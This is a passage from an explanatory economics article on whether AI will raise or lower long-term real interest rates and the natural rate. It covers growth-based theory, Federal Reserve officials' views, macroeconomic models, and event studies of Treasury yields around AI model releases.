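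Most earlier studies estimated real rates by subtracting a statistical forecast of inflation, usually based on past inflation, from ordinary bond yields. Chow and his co-authors instead use inflation-linked government bonds from 14 countries, whose yields are already real, and subtract an estimate of each government's default risk. Their second measure uses ordinary bonds from a larger group of countries and subtracts the inflation that professional forecasters expect. The forecasts cover up to 89 countries and also include expected growth over the next ten years. The test uses long-term rates because the relationship between growth and real rates can reverse in the short run, when a central bank raises rates and slows the economy.

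The figures below are the rise in the real interest rate, in percentage points, that goes with one extra percentage point of expected annual growth. Each range covers GDP growth and consumption growth.

| What is compared | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels across countries and dates | 0.60–0.65 | 0.19 |
| Changes between one survey and the next | 0.50–0.99 | 0.23–0.42 |
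| Changes over two years | 0.41–0.44 | 0.28–0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |

Every estimate is positive, and the average for the changes is 0.53. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields were also followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. However, these periods overlap, so there are fewer independent cases than data points.

The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. Changes in expected growth explain at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. To avoid distortions from crises, Chow and colleagues also left out cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys. Their data therefore include nothing like a jump from 2% growth to 30%, and applying their estimate to such a jump is a guess. If the real rate rises by 0.53 points for each point of growth, an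 increase in growth from 1.5% to 10% would raise it by about 4.5 points, roughly half of what the equation gives with θ = 1.

Other estimates of the effect are larger. In Rachel's model, interest rates rise by about 1.5 percentage points for each extra point of growth. Under CBO's rule of thumb, they rise by 2.45 points for each extra point of productivity growth, measured with capital held constant. Companies respond to higher productivity by adding capital, so each extra point of productivity growth eventually raises output growth by about 1.5 points. Dividing 2.45 by 1.5 gives a rise in interest rates of about 1.6 points per point of output growth, close to Rachel's figure and three times the average in the cross-country data.

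A correlation could also arise if something else raised both growth forecasts and interest rates. The abstract of a later version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), states that higher expected growth causes long-term real rates to rise. The 2026 version, which Christensen and Rudebusch cite, still concludes that either fast growth or a threat to humanity would raise those rates.

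The evidence for the extinction effect is indirect. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies suggest that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But a person with a fatal disease can still save for their children, while nobody could benefit from savings after human extinction. Someone who fears extinction may also save in case it doesn't happen.

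### From low rates to long timelines

The paper grew out of an online post, *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). AGI is artificial general intelligence, and the EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. Chow and colleagues argued that long-term real interest rates would be very high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or the market was badly wrong. They estimated that if the market was wrong, investors could easily make $1 trillion in US Treasury bonds alone. They leaned towards the first explanation but called their argument "only one model among a mixture" that people should use.

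Real rates have risen since then. The 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years, when Halperin recorded his interview on 31 March 2026. He attributed most of the increase since the pandemic to the Fed's fight against inflation, and said that rates were still far below what 30% growth would imply. He added that growth of 5% instead of 2% or 3% would be hard to detect in interest rates.

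The argument is weaker against people who think transformative AI is possible but far from certain. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that within 30 years AI either kills everyone or makes them so rich that money hardly matters to them. A lender then values repayment only in the other 90% of cases, and asks for about 11% more at the end of the 30 years. This raises the annual interest rate by less than 0.4 percentage points. A 25% chance raises it by about one point, and a 50% chance by a little over two.

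Uncertainty about impatience and θ alone makes the predicted real rate uncertain by more than one percentage point. A real rate of 2.75% therefore makes it unlikely that bond investors as a group think transformative AI will probably arrive within 30 years, but it would be hard to tell whether they put the chance at zero or at one in five.

Low rates may also reflect doubt about what capable AI would do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts, who disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less about how fast AI will advance. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the economists in the survey expected American labour productivity to grow by 3.2% in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly, compared with about 1.9% in 2025. If consumption growth rose by the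 same 1.3 points, the real rate would rise by 1.3 points with θ = 1, and by 0.7 points on the average cross-country estimate. An investor could therefore expect very capable AI within a few years and still think a real yield of 2.75% was reasonable.

### Who sets the price of bonds

Prices can reflect a view only if people with money act on it. Investors who expect extremely fast growth are a small group, while the US government's debt is about as large as American GDP. Many of these investors would also rather buy shares in AI companies or start one than sell Treasury bonds. Halperin noted that people in San Francisco were moving tens of billions of dollars because of such beliefs. That money raises the value of AI companies directly, but it affects Treasury yields only through what the companies borrow and what investors sell to buy the shares.

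Someone who wanted to bet that real interest rates would rise could borrow at a fixed rate for decades and spend the money now, or short inflation-linked bonds by borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A 30-year inflation-linked bond that yields 2.75% loses about a fifth of its value if its yield rises by one percentage point. The 30-year real rate reached its highest level in at least 20 years in 2026, so people who made this bet in early 2023 had probably made money by then, before subtracting the cost of holding the position.

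But the scenarios that motivate this bet also make its winnings less useful. If AI kills everyone, nobody can collect them, and if it makes everyone rich, the winner hardly needs them. The profit is useful only if other investors change their minds earlier, while money still matters. Until then, the short seller has to pay the bond's interest and cover losses whenever yields fall. Borrowing to spend is no easier, since few lenders will offer a 30-year loan against wealth the borrower merely expects.

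The investors who set bond prices might not save less even if they believed in fast growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a blog post replying to the paper, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". New products are hard to fit into the equation, which assumes that an extra dollar matters less to richer people. If AI leads to treatments that nobody can buy today, a dollar in 2045 might be worth more than a dollar now even to someone ten times as rich, who would then have good reason to save. Chow and his co-authors accept that in such a world the prospect of faster growth would leave interest rates unchanged. The same would be true if people cared only about how their consumption compared with their neighbours', since growth that lifted everybody equally would make nobody feel richer.

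The gains from AI may also go to people who don't hold bonds. Suppose total consumption grows by 10% a year, but a small group of owners receives almost all of the increase and everyone else's consumption grows by 1.5%. If bondholders belong to the second group, they will accept a real rate of 2.5%. But the owners would borrow at any rate below 11% to spend some of their future wealth now, which would push the rate above 2.5% unless something stopped them from borrowing.

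People who already own valuable shares can borrow against them, but wealth that depends on founding a company in 2035, or on a share price that may still collapse, makes poor collateral. Much of the gain from AI may be of this kind, and many of the people who will receive it don't know that yet. Bonds belong largely to investors who hold them for other reasons, such as pension funds, which need safe income to pay retired workers.

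## Why AI might lower the natural rate, and what the models find

If most of the gains from AI go to a small group of owners, the natural rate could fall. Workers who fear for their jobs may save more, wealthy people may save most of what they gain, and nervous investors may pay more for safe bonds. Some Federal Reserve officials separately claim that AI will lower inflation, allowing the Fed to set a lower policy rate.

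### Workers who fear for their jobs

People save partly in case things go wrong, which economists call precautionary saving. The Ramsey rule leaves this out because it assumes people know how fast their consumption will grow. Suppose instead that AI leaves average consumption growth at 1.5% a year, but everyone has a 5% chance each year of losing their job and cutting their spending by 30%. Spending by the other 95% then grows by 3.2%.

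With θ = 1, a dollar is worth 43% more to someone who has had to cut back that far, so people will accept a lower return on savings they could use if that happened. The real rate falls from 2.5% to 1.8%, and with θ = 2 it falls from 4% to 1.5%.

A 5% yearly risk is high for a whole workforce. With a 1% risk and θ = 1, the rate falls by only 0.14 points. Faster growth could also cancel this fall. In the 5% example, the rate returns to 2.5% if AI adds about 0.7 points a year to everyone's consumption growth.

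There is little sign of such saving yet. Americans are saving very little, and in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) judged that AI had not yet had a substantial effect on total employment. He did cite payroll data showing that people starting their careers in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen behind other workers. But young workers have little income to save, so their fears would hardly affect the national interest rate.

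Barr also describes a "jobless boom", in which AI replaces people in many professions so quickly that a large share of the population becomes unemployable. Workers who still had jobs would then have a strong reason to save, but those who had lost theirs would run down their savings, which would offset some of the effect.

### Income moving to people who save more

AI could also move income from workers to the owners of capital. In a footnote to *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026), Musalem, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reasons that if AI displaces workers, labour's share of income falls, inequality rises, and the natural rate comes under downward pressure.

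The size of the effect depends on how much more owners save than workers. Suppose 5% of GDP moves from wages to profits, and owners save 60 cents of each extra dollar while workers would have saved 20. Saving then rises by 2% of GDP. In the middle row of the saving-and-investment example in the first section, that would lower the real rate by 1.2 points, offsetting the effect of an extra 2% of GDP in AI investment.

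CBO's rule of thumb gives a different answer because it also includes capital's share of income. When production relies more on capital, another unit of it usually earns more, so companies want to invest more. Under the rule, a 5-point rise in capital's share raises the natural rate by about 2.2 points and the extra saving lowers it by 1.2, so the rate ends up nearly a point higher. For the rate to fall, owners would have to save about 70 cents more of each dollar than workers do. That gap is large but not impossible, since companies keep much of their profit instead of paying it out.

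The rule assumes that a higher capital share makes companies want to invest more. If the extra profits come from market power, investment does little to offset the extra saving, and the natural rate falls.

### Demand for safe assets

The natural rate is usually a rate on safe lending, so it also depends on how much extra return investors want for bearing risk. Suppose capital earns 8% and investors want 6 percentage points extra, which leaves a safe rate of 2%. If AI raises the return on capital to 9% but makes the future so uncertain that investors want 7.5 points extra, the safe rate falls to 1.5%.

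Demand for safe assets has had a large effect on the natural rate in the past. Melina and Villa (2025), in *From Servers to Rates*, estimate that shifts in the extra return people require on their assets explain 51% to 62% of the variation in the American natural rate since 1980, depending on the horizon. Changes in the efficiency of investment in computing explain 1% to 3%. The model does not explain what caused the shifts in required returns. Melina and Villa suggest that greater economic risk or an ageing population could have made people want more safe assets, and nothing in the estimate ties the shifts to AI.

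AI would probably affect demand for safe assets most if the boom failed. While the boom lasts, the safe rate can rise even if investors demand a much higher return for taking risk, as in Wachter and Wachter's calculation.

### Lower inflation and a lower policy rate

Kevin Warsh made his case for lower interest rates before he became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2026. In December 2025, he predicted an exceptional wave of productivity gains as businesses adopted AI (Mena and Towfighi, *Trump's Fed pick says AI could push down interest rates soon*). He also argued that AI could do much to slow inflation (Schmedders 2026, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*). Companies that produce more with the same workers have lower costs per unit, so they can raise prices less. Stephen Miran, then a Fed governor, made a similar argument in November 2025.

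This argument is about the policy rate, which depends on inflation as well as the natural rate. The table uses CBO's version of the Fed's rule, with unemployment at its normal level.

| What AI does | Natural rate | Inflation | Target policy rate | Target minus inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 1% | 3% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Lowers inflation | 1% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Lowers inflation, raises the natural rate | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
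| Raises the natural rate | 2% | 3% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Lowers both | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

If AI lowered inflation to 2% and raised the natural rate to 2%, the Fed could cut its policy rate from 4.5% to 4%. Warsh would be right that AI had allowed a cut, and Barr that it had raised the natural rate. But the Fed can make this cut only once, because it does not want inflation below 2%. After that, the policy rate follows the natural rate.

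Christensen and Rudebusch think the Miran–Warsh view is in effect a claim about the natural rate. If AI keeps expanding what the economy can produce, the Fed can hold real rates low for some time without overheating the economy, and they treat this as a lower natural rate. The reasoning is sound as long as production grows faster than spending. It is harder to defend over a decade, because people normally spend more as they get richer. Spending could lag for that long if the gains went mostly to people who save them, but then inequality would be causing both the lower natural rate and the disinflation.

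### Where Barr and Warsh disagree

Barr accepts part of Warsh's argument, that a lasting rise in productivity growth would let wages and output grow faster without pushing up inflation. He still expects the natural rate to rise, because of more investment and possibly less saving. His base case is that AI disrupts the labour market temporarily before raising real wages. His argument about saving depends on this, because households that expected a jobless boom would have no reason to count on higher earnings.

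Barr and Warsh disagree about how much AI raises demand relative to supply. According to InvestmentNews' *For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals ‘American Ingenuity’*, David Doyle, an economist at Macquarie Group, took Warsh's remarks at his Senate confirmation hearing to mean that AI would raise supply a lot and have a more limited effect on demand. Barr expects a strong effect on demand and warned that AI could raise inflation in the short term, for example if data centres need more electricity than the grid can deliver. He therefore doubted that the AI boom would be a reason to lower the policy rate.

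Expectations largely determine which of them is right. Economists at the Chicago Fed work through two cases in a paper that builds on a speech by Austan Goolsbee, the bank's president:

- People see the productivity growth coming. They want to spend early, so the natural rate rises, and a central bank that follows it raises its policy rate.
- The growth takes people by surprise. They have no reason to spend early, so the natural rate doesn't change. Costs and inflation fall once the growth arrives, and the central bank cuts its policy rate.

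Investors saw this boom coming. Share prices have risen sharply and companies are building ahead of demand, which is why Musalem compares AI to a "news shock", an expected increase in future supply that raises spending today. McKay suspects that households are less forward-looking, but those who own shares already spend more because higher share prices have made them wealthier.

How long the gains last also matters. Suppose consumption moves in line with productivity and normally grows by 1.5% a year, and the natural rate is 2.5%, as in the Ramsey rule with θ = 1. Now suppose AI raises productivity by an extra 2% this year.

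1. If people expect half the gain to fade next year, they expect consumption to grow by only 0.5%. The natural rate falls to about 1.5%.
2. If they expect the gain to last but not to be repeated, expected growth is still 1.5% and the natural rate stays at 2.5%.
3. If they expect another 2% gain every year, expected growth is 3.5% and the natural rate rises to about 4.5%.

A productivity gain lowers the natural rate only if it fades, and AI optimists don't expect it to. Warsh said on 16 November 2026 that growth could stay well above its long-run average if AI speeds up the discovery of ideas, according to Rugaber's *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026). In the standard theory, that would raise the natural rate. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, had said three days earlier that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates even if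 inflation fell. In February he had said more cautiously that persistent gains would probably raise the neutral rate (another name for the natural rate) "at least temporarily", according to The Star's *Fed sees AI lifting neutral interest rate* (2026).

The evidence from 2026 favours Barr on inflation. Musalem's staff estimated only a 25% probability that the American economy was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter, while demand for chips and electricity was already strong. In October smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record, and several Fed officials said data-centre construction was adding to inflation. Rugaber notes that Warsh did not mention inflation in his November speech, though he warned of job losses and a fall in share prices. Inflation could still fall later, once AI has raised productivity across the economy.

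Supporters of lower rates often cite the late 1990s, when Alan Greenspan's Fed recognised that computers were raising productivity and did not raise its policy rate even though the economy seemed to be growing too fast. Musalem points out that the Fed didn't cut rates either. It kept the policy rate above 5% while core inflation fell from about 3% towards 2%, so the real policy rate stayed above 3%. When it did cut, in 1998, it was responding to a financial crisis, and it reversed the cuts within about a year. Cheap imports, smaller budget deficits and a recession in Asia were also holding inflation down, and Musalem says such forces are now absent or working in the opposite direction.

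Some people also argue that low interest rates would speed up investment in AI and so bring lower inflation sooner. Musalem replies that this argument requires confidence in both the technology and the Fed's ability to influence it. If the public came to doubt that inflation would return to 2%, lenders would want more compensation and long-term rates could rise. Interest rates would probably have little effect on AI investment, since a one-percentage-point increase raises the yearly cost of using a chip by only about 4%.

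Soon after taking over, Warsh set up a task force on productivity and jobs to study what AI means for the Fed's decisions. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) page lists its leaders as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic, and the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma. By late November the task force had not decided how the Fed should adjust interest rates in response to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026). At its conference, Warsh asked whether the benefits of AI would go to workers, to consumers through lower prices, or to the owners of capital. The natural rate is more likely to fall if the benefits go to the owners of capital.

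Fed staff are also modelling three scenarios, which EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (2026) describes as shared productivity gains, displaced workers, and disappointing returns after heavy investment. Shared gains would probably raise the natural rate. Disappointing returns would lower it, because companies would stop competing for funds. Worker displacement could move it either way, since anxious workers and rich owners would save more, which lowers the rate, while companies would still want to invest, which raises it.

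### A model with two kinds of capital

Melina, of the International Monetary Fund, and Villa, of the Bank of Italy, quantify part of this debate with a model of the American economy. The model includes households, companies and a central bank, and is fitted to quarterly data from 1980 to mid-2024. It separates information and communication technology (ICT) capital, which covers equipment and software but not data centre buildings, from all other business capital. ICT capital loses about 21% of its value a year, and other capital about 10%.

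Companies in the model combine the two kinds of capital with labour:

Y = A N^α E^(1−α)

E = [b K^((σ−1)/σ) + c L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, A is productivity, N is ordinary capital, K is ICT capital and L is hours worked, while α, b and c are constants that set how much each input matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily ICT capital replaces labour. If ICT capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use σ% more of it for each hour of work. When σ is above 1, they replace so much labour that ICT capital's share of income rises. When σ is below 1, they still need workers to run the machines, so its share falls.

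Melina and Villa estimate σ at 1.51, with a 95% range of 0.94 to 2.07. On data from 2000 onwards the estimate is 1.12, with a range of 0.48 to 1.77. Computers seem to have replaced labour fairly easily in the past, but both ranges include values below 1, so σ may not be above 1. The data also come from a period when few companies used AI.

They then simulate an improvement that gives companies more usable ICT capital for each dollar they invest:

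1. Companies raise ICT investment gradually, because installing new systems and retraining staff is costly. It peaks at almost 10% above normal.
2. At first they invest slightly less in other things and households consume less. The natural rate falls.
3. The new capital makes workers and other machines more productive. Incomes and spending rise, and the natural rate climbs above its starting level and stays there.
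4. Inflation rises by about 0.1 percentage points a year at its peak, and the central bank slowly raises its policy rate. After five years output is about 0.6% higher.

Melina and Villa explain that the rate falls at first because households save more to earn higher returns later. The usual argument, by contrast, is that an investment boom raises rates straight away. Their model ties the real rate to consumption growth, much as the Ramsey rule does. While companies are still increasing investment, they take a growing share of output and consumption slips, so the rate is low. It rises once consumption starts to recover.

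The size of the dip depends on σ. If σ is 3, ICT investment peaks at 18% above normal and the natural rate first falls by about 0.1 points, then rebounds strongly. If σ is 0.5, investment peaks at less than 4%, consumption rises from the start, and there is no dip.

Two paths for ICT investment represent the AI boom. This investment was a little over 4% of US GDP in 2024. The conservative path continues the trend since 2003 and reaches 4.3% by 2029. The ambitious path reaches 5.0%, above the peak of about 4.5% in 2000. The table gives the average yearly effect over five years, in percentage points.

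| Path | σ | GDP growth | Inflation | Natural rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Conservative | 1.51 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Conservative | 3 | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Ambitious | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Ambitious | 1.51 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Ambitious | 3 | 0.22 | 0.17 | −0.03 |

Melina and Villa summarise these results as a rise of up to 0.7 points in the natural rate, 0.1 to 0.9 in growth and 0.1 to 0.8 in inflation. At their own estimate of σ, though, the natural rate barely moves. The 0.7 comes from setting σ at 0.5, which makes ICT capital a poor substitute for labour. Companies would not normally invest so much in that case, so Melina and Villa assume a much larger improvement in technology to reach the same 5%. A σ of 0.5 is also outside the range they estimate from the full data, so 0.7 points is an extreme result.

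The five-year average also understates the later rise in the natural rate because it includes the early fall. After 2029, the rise would probably be larger than the table suggests.

Inflation rises in all six cases, which counts against Warsh's view, but the model leaves out the effect he relies on. In the model, new ICT capital makes workers more productive, but AI does not directly raise the productivity of everything else. Melina and Villa left this effect out because economists disagree about its size. They advise central banks to judge whether AI is replacing workers or helping them. If a central bank missed a rise in the natural rate, it would let inflation persist. If it tightened while AI was displacing workers, it would slow the economy unnecessarily.

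American ICT investment is probably already ahead of the ambitious path, which rises by less than 0.2 points of GDP a year. Computers alone account for a little over 1% of GDP, and in the third quarter of 2026 business spending on them was growing at about 55% a year in dollars. A full year at that pace would add about half a point of GDP, nearly as much as the ambitious path adds in three years. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, but total ICT investment could reach 5% of GDP in 2027, two years earlier than on the ambitious path. At a σ of 1.51 the effect on the natural rate would still be small, since even five times the figure in the table is only 0.1 points.

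### Productivity, ageing and the long run

The estimates are much larger when AI raises productivity directly. In *What Next for r∗?* (2025), Rachel models global saving and investment, and attributes the fall in the natural rate since 1990 to longer retirements and slower growth in productivity and population. According to Christensen and Rudebusch's summary of his results, an AI productivity boom could partly reverse the fall by greatly increasing demand for capital.

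Barr cites an estimate that AI could raise annual productivity growth, for given amounts of labour and capital, by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points over the next decade. Companies would add capital in response, so output growth would rise by about 0.5 to 1.4 points. At Rachel's figure of 1.5 points of interest for each point of growth, the natural rate would rise by 0.7 to 2 points.

Barr says these numbers would be smaller if AI only kept productivity growth near its usual pace, which could happen because the effects of earlier inventions are fading. The natural rate would then stay roughly where it is, whereas without AI it would have fallen.

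Ageing also continues to push the natural rate down. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, sets the two forces against each other in a model of workers and retired people. Workers choose how much to save and how many children to have, and they may or may not live to retire. In the simplest version of his equations, they save this share of their potential income (full-time wages plus dividends):

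βγ / (2 + βγ)

Here γ is the chance of living to retirement and β is how much people value consumption in retirement relative to consumption now. With β at 0.5, raising γ from 70% to 80% increases the share saved from 14.9% to 16.7%. The extra saving adds to the capital stock, which lowers the return on capital and the real interest rate.

Better AI raises the return on all capital, most of all on AI capital, and companies move investment from ordinary capital to AI. Yango proves that longer lives and better AI push returns in opposite directions, whatever the exact form of people's preferences. In his simulations, longer lives account for most of the swings in the economy, while AI matters mainly for the return on AI capital. He models AI as a burst of progress whose effect on output gradually fades, so its effect on interest rates also fades, while longer lives have lasting effects.

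Neither Yango's model nor Melina and Villa's includes trade or lending between countries. Foreign lenders would probably reduce any rise in American interest rates, as they did in the 1990s. In both models workers also own a share of the companies or their capital, so when AI moves income from wages to profits, the same households receive it. The models therefore cannot show whether AI would lower the natural rate by making most workers poorer and a small group of owners richer.

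## What bond markets have done when AI advanced

In theory, better AI could raise or lower bond yields, so several economists have looked at what bond investors did when AI improved. They use event studies, which compare market moves around dated news, usually the release of a new AI model, with moves on other days. If investors think better AI means faster growth or more demand for capital, yields should rise when a model is better than they expected, but in most of these studies yields fell.

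### Thirty releases by four labs

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) started this line of research. Its latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Yields on both ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds fell around these dates, by an average of more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

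In their main calculation, Andrews and Farboodi track yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. Many of these windows overlap, so they treat each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of every release whose window includes that day.

To test whether chance could produce such falls, the calculation was repeated for 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates in each calendar year as there were real releases. The result depends on the length of the window. With 15 trading days on each side, the p-value is 0.04 after a correction for testing many bonds at once. If releases had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this extreme about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side, the p-value is 0.13, which economists would not normally count as evidence. A second test, which shifts the yield data forwards and backwards relative to the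 release dates, gives weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.15.

The results are clearer when Andrews and Farboodi separate good news about AI from bad. They use the forecasting website Metaculus, where people predict when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved closer for 17 of the releases and further away for the other 13. Yields fell by a statistically significant amount only around the 17 releases, with a p-value of 0.007 for the 15-day window.

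Andrews and Farboodi fit an equation like the one in the saving argument to real yields more than ten years ahead and find that the average AI release lowered them by 0.098 percentage points. With θ = 2, that means investors cut their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 points. Alternatively, they cut their estimate of the yearly probability of an event that would make bonds irrelevant, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points.

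These changes add up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly probability over 30 releases, and neither total is believable. The first would remove almost all of the 1.5% growth that the earlier examples treated as normal. The second is possible only if investors started with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%, and real yields in 2022 were too low for that. Extreme events also cannot be the whole explanation, because they would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless and leave their relative price unchanged, whereas that price did change at longer maturities.

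Andrews and Farboodi have become more cautious about what the falls in yields mean. The first version of their paper, titled *Pricing Transformative AI*, concluded that AI releases had led investors to expect less growth, less existential risk or both. The 2026 version adds several explanations in which investors expect more growth and yields fall anyway, and concludes that the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

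### Open and closed models

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, adds releases of open-weight models, which Andrews and Farboodi mostly left out. Anyone can download, modify and run these models, whereas companies keep the internals of closed models secret. His sample has 47 releases between November 2022 and August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open. The table shows the change in yields, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it.

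| Treasury bond | Closed releases | Open releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −10 | −5 |
| 5 years | −20 | +12 |
| 10 years | −20 | +13 |
| 30 years | −18 | +13 |

The falls in yields around closed releases are statistically clear at maturities of five years and longer. The rises around open releases are less certain, with p-values of 0.06 to 0.13. When Björkegren combines the two groups, the effect is close to zero.

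Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is odd that their releases move yields in opposite directions. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many more firms to invest in their own systems, which would raise the demand for credit, or that investors expect the gains to go to different people. The two kinds of release may also have happened to fall at different points in the bond market's swings. He also split the sample by the model's quality, its distance from the best model of the time and whether an open model came from China, but none of these explained the pattern.

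He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast closer and those that pushed it back, the split Andrews and Farboodi rely on. They have since added 14 Meta and DeepSeek releases to their sample. Yields still fell around the good-news releases, but the result was less significant. The evidence that investors were reacting to faster AI progress therefore depends a good deal on which releases economists count.

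### The rise in the natural rate

Christensen and Rudebusch separate the natural rate (r*) from the other parts of a yield, which neither of the previous two studies does. They ask whether news about AI, government borrowing or the Federal Reserve can explain the rise in r* since 2020.

The four daily estimates of r* all come from bond prices with the term premium removed. The first uses ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds. The second also uses surveys of forecasters, and removes the extra yield investors want because inflation-protected bonds are harder to sell. The third uses only inflation-protected bonds, and the fourth does the same but also removes this extra yield. The estimates often differ by about a percentage point, but all have risen by about a point or more from their lows.

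The method has three steps:

1. Choose the news dates. There are 26 AI releases, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to September 2025, and 52 fiscal events from 2020 onwards, such as official cost estimates of bills, budget votes and election results.
2. Add up the changes in r* from the day before each event to the day after it, and ignore all other days.
3. Compare the sum with the total rise in r* from its lowest point to 30 September 2025.

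The table gives the results in basis points.

| Estimate of r* | Total rise from the low | Fiscal windows | AI windows | Fed meeting windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds | 96 | 17 | −27 | −31 |
| With surveys and adjustment for ease of sale | 147 | 34 | −35 | −39 |
| Inflation-protected bonds only | 123 | 18 | −26 | −16 |
| Inflation-protected bonds, adjusted for ease of sale | 100 | 21 | −23 | −6 |
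| Average | 116 | 23 | −28 | −23 |

On average the three kinds of news together lowered r* by 28 basis points, so it must have risen by about 144 points on other days (the figure is approximate because some windows overlap). Christensen and Rudebusch conclude that a significant force they have not identified is raising r*. They suggest global causes, such as Asian exporters and oil producers buying fewer Western assets.

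AI releases could not have caused the first part of the rise in r*, because r* reached its lows between August 2020 and November 2021, at least a year before ChatGPT. Most of the increase had happened by the end of 2023. AI might still have added to r* after that, but r* fell in the windows around AI releases.

The 23-basis-point rise in the fiscal windows is small and not statistically significant, but its size is reasonable. The official projection of federal debt ten years ahead rose by about 20% of GDP over the period. Rachel estimates that each additional percentage point of debt relative to GDP raises the natural rate by one to two basis points, which implies a rise of 20 to 40 basis points.

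Christensen and Rudebusch included Fed meetings because investors might respond to news about AI and deficits only when the Fed comments on the long-run outlook. This looked plausible before 2020, because almost all of the fall in long-term yields had happened in the three days around Fed meetings. Since 2020, yields and r* have risen overall but fallen slightly around the meetings, so news from the Fed does not seem to explain the rise.

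The fall in the AI windows is only moderately certain. It is significant at the 5% level for one of the four estimates, at the 10% level for two, and at neither level for the fourth. Christensen and Rudebusch say it is spread fairly evenly over the releases.

The 10-year Treasury yield fell by an average of 1.32 basis points a day over the 75 trading days in the AI windows, or about 99 basis points in all, while r* fell by only 28. Most of the drop in yields must therefore have come from lower term premiums or from lower expected interest rates over the next few years. A central banker who treated the whole drop in yields as a fall in r* would overestimate the fall in r* more than threefold.

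PIMCO is a large bond manager whose clients gain when yields fall. Its paper *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* counts 43 days since January 2023 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released a significant model. On those days, the real yield that investors expect for the five years starting five years ahead fell by a total of about 100 basis points. It rose by about 200 on all other days, for a net rise of about 100. PIMCO attributes around half of the fall in long-term yields on release days to the term premium.

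PIMCO reports no significance test, but figures in Christensen and Rudebusch imply roughly that this forward yield typically moves about 5 basis points a day, so its total change over 43 random days would usually be within about 33 points of zero. A fall of 100 points would be very unlikely if PIMCO chose the days without regard to what yields did. Christensen and Rudebusch find a fall of about 63 points in the same yield, using 26 releases and three-day windows, but it is not statistically significant.

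### What a fall on release days could mean

PIMCO's preferred explanation is that households save more as a precaution because they fear for their jobs. Andrews and Farboodi find almost no sign that releases made investors less certain about future consumption growth. However, their test measures uncertainty about the whole economy, and workers can fear for their own jobs even if they are sure total consumption will grow. Christensen and Rudebusch found no support for PIMCO's explanation in saving rates.

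A related explanation is that AI news makes wealthy shareholders richer, and they put part of their gains into bonds. If so, share prices should rise around releases. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much differently around releases than around random dates. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because share prices are so volatile that a modest effect would be hard to see.

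The finance economists Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), published in the newsletter thetwocents, that AI could make public finances safer. When productivity grows faster, tax revenue rises almost automatically while most government spending does not. CBO estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending such as pensions and health care. Treasury bondholders are therefore betting on productivity, and good news about AI should make their bonds more valuable.

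They find that the 10-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days around 17 releases, and by 9 over fifteen days. They also calculate that 0.1 points of extra productivity growth would lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced it in. On that basis, investors would need to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.013 points per release to produce a fall of 9 basis points. That small rise is in the expected direction and is much easier to believe than the falling growth forecasts in the saving argument.

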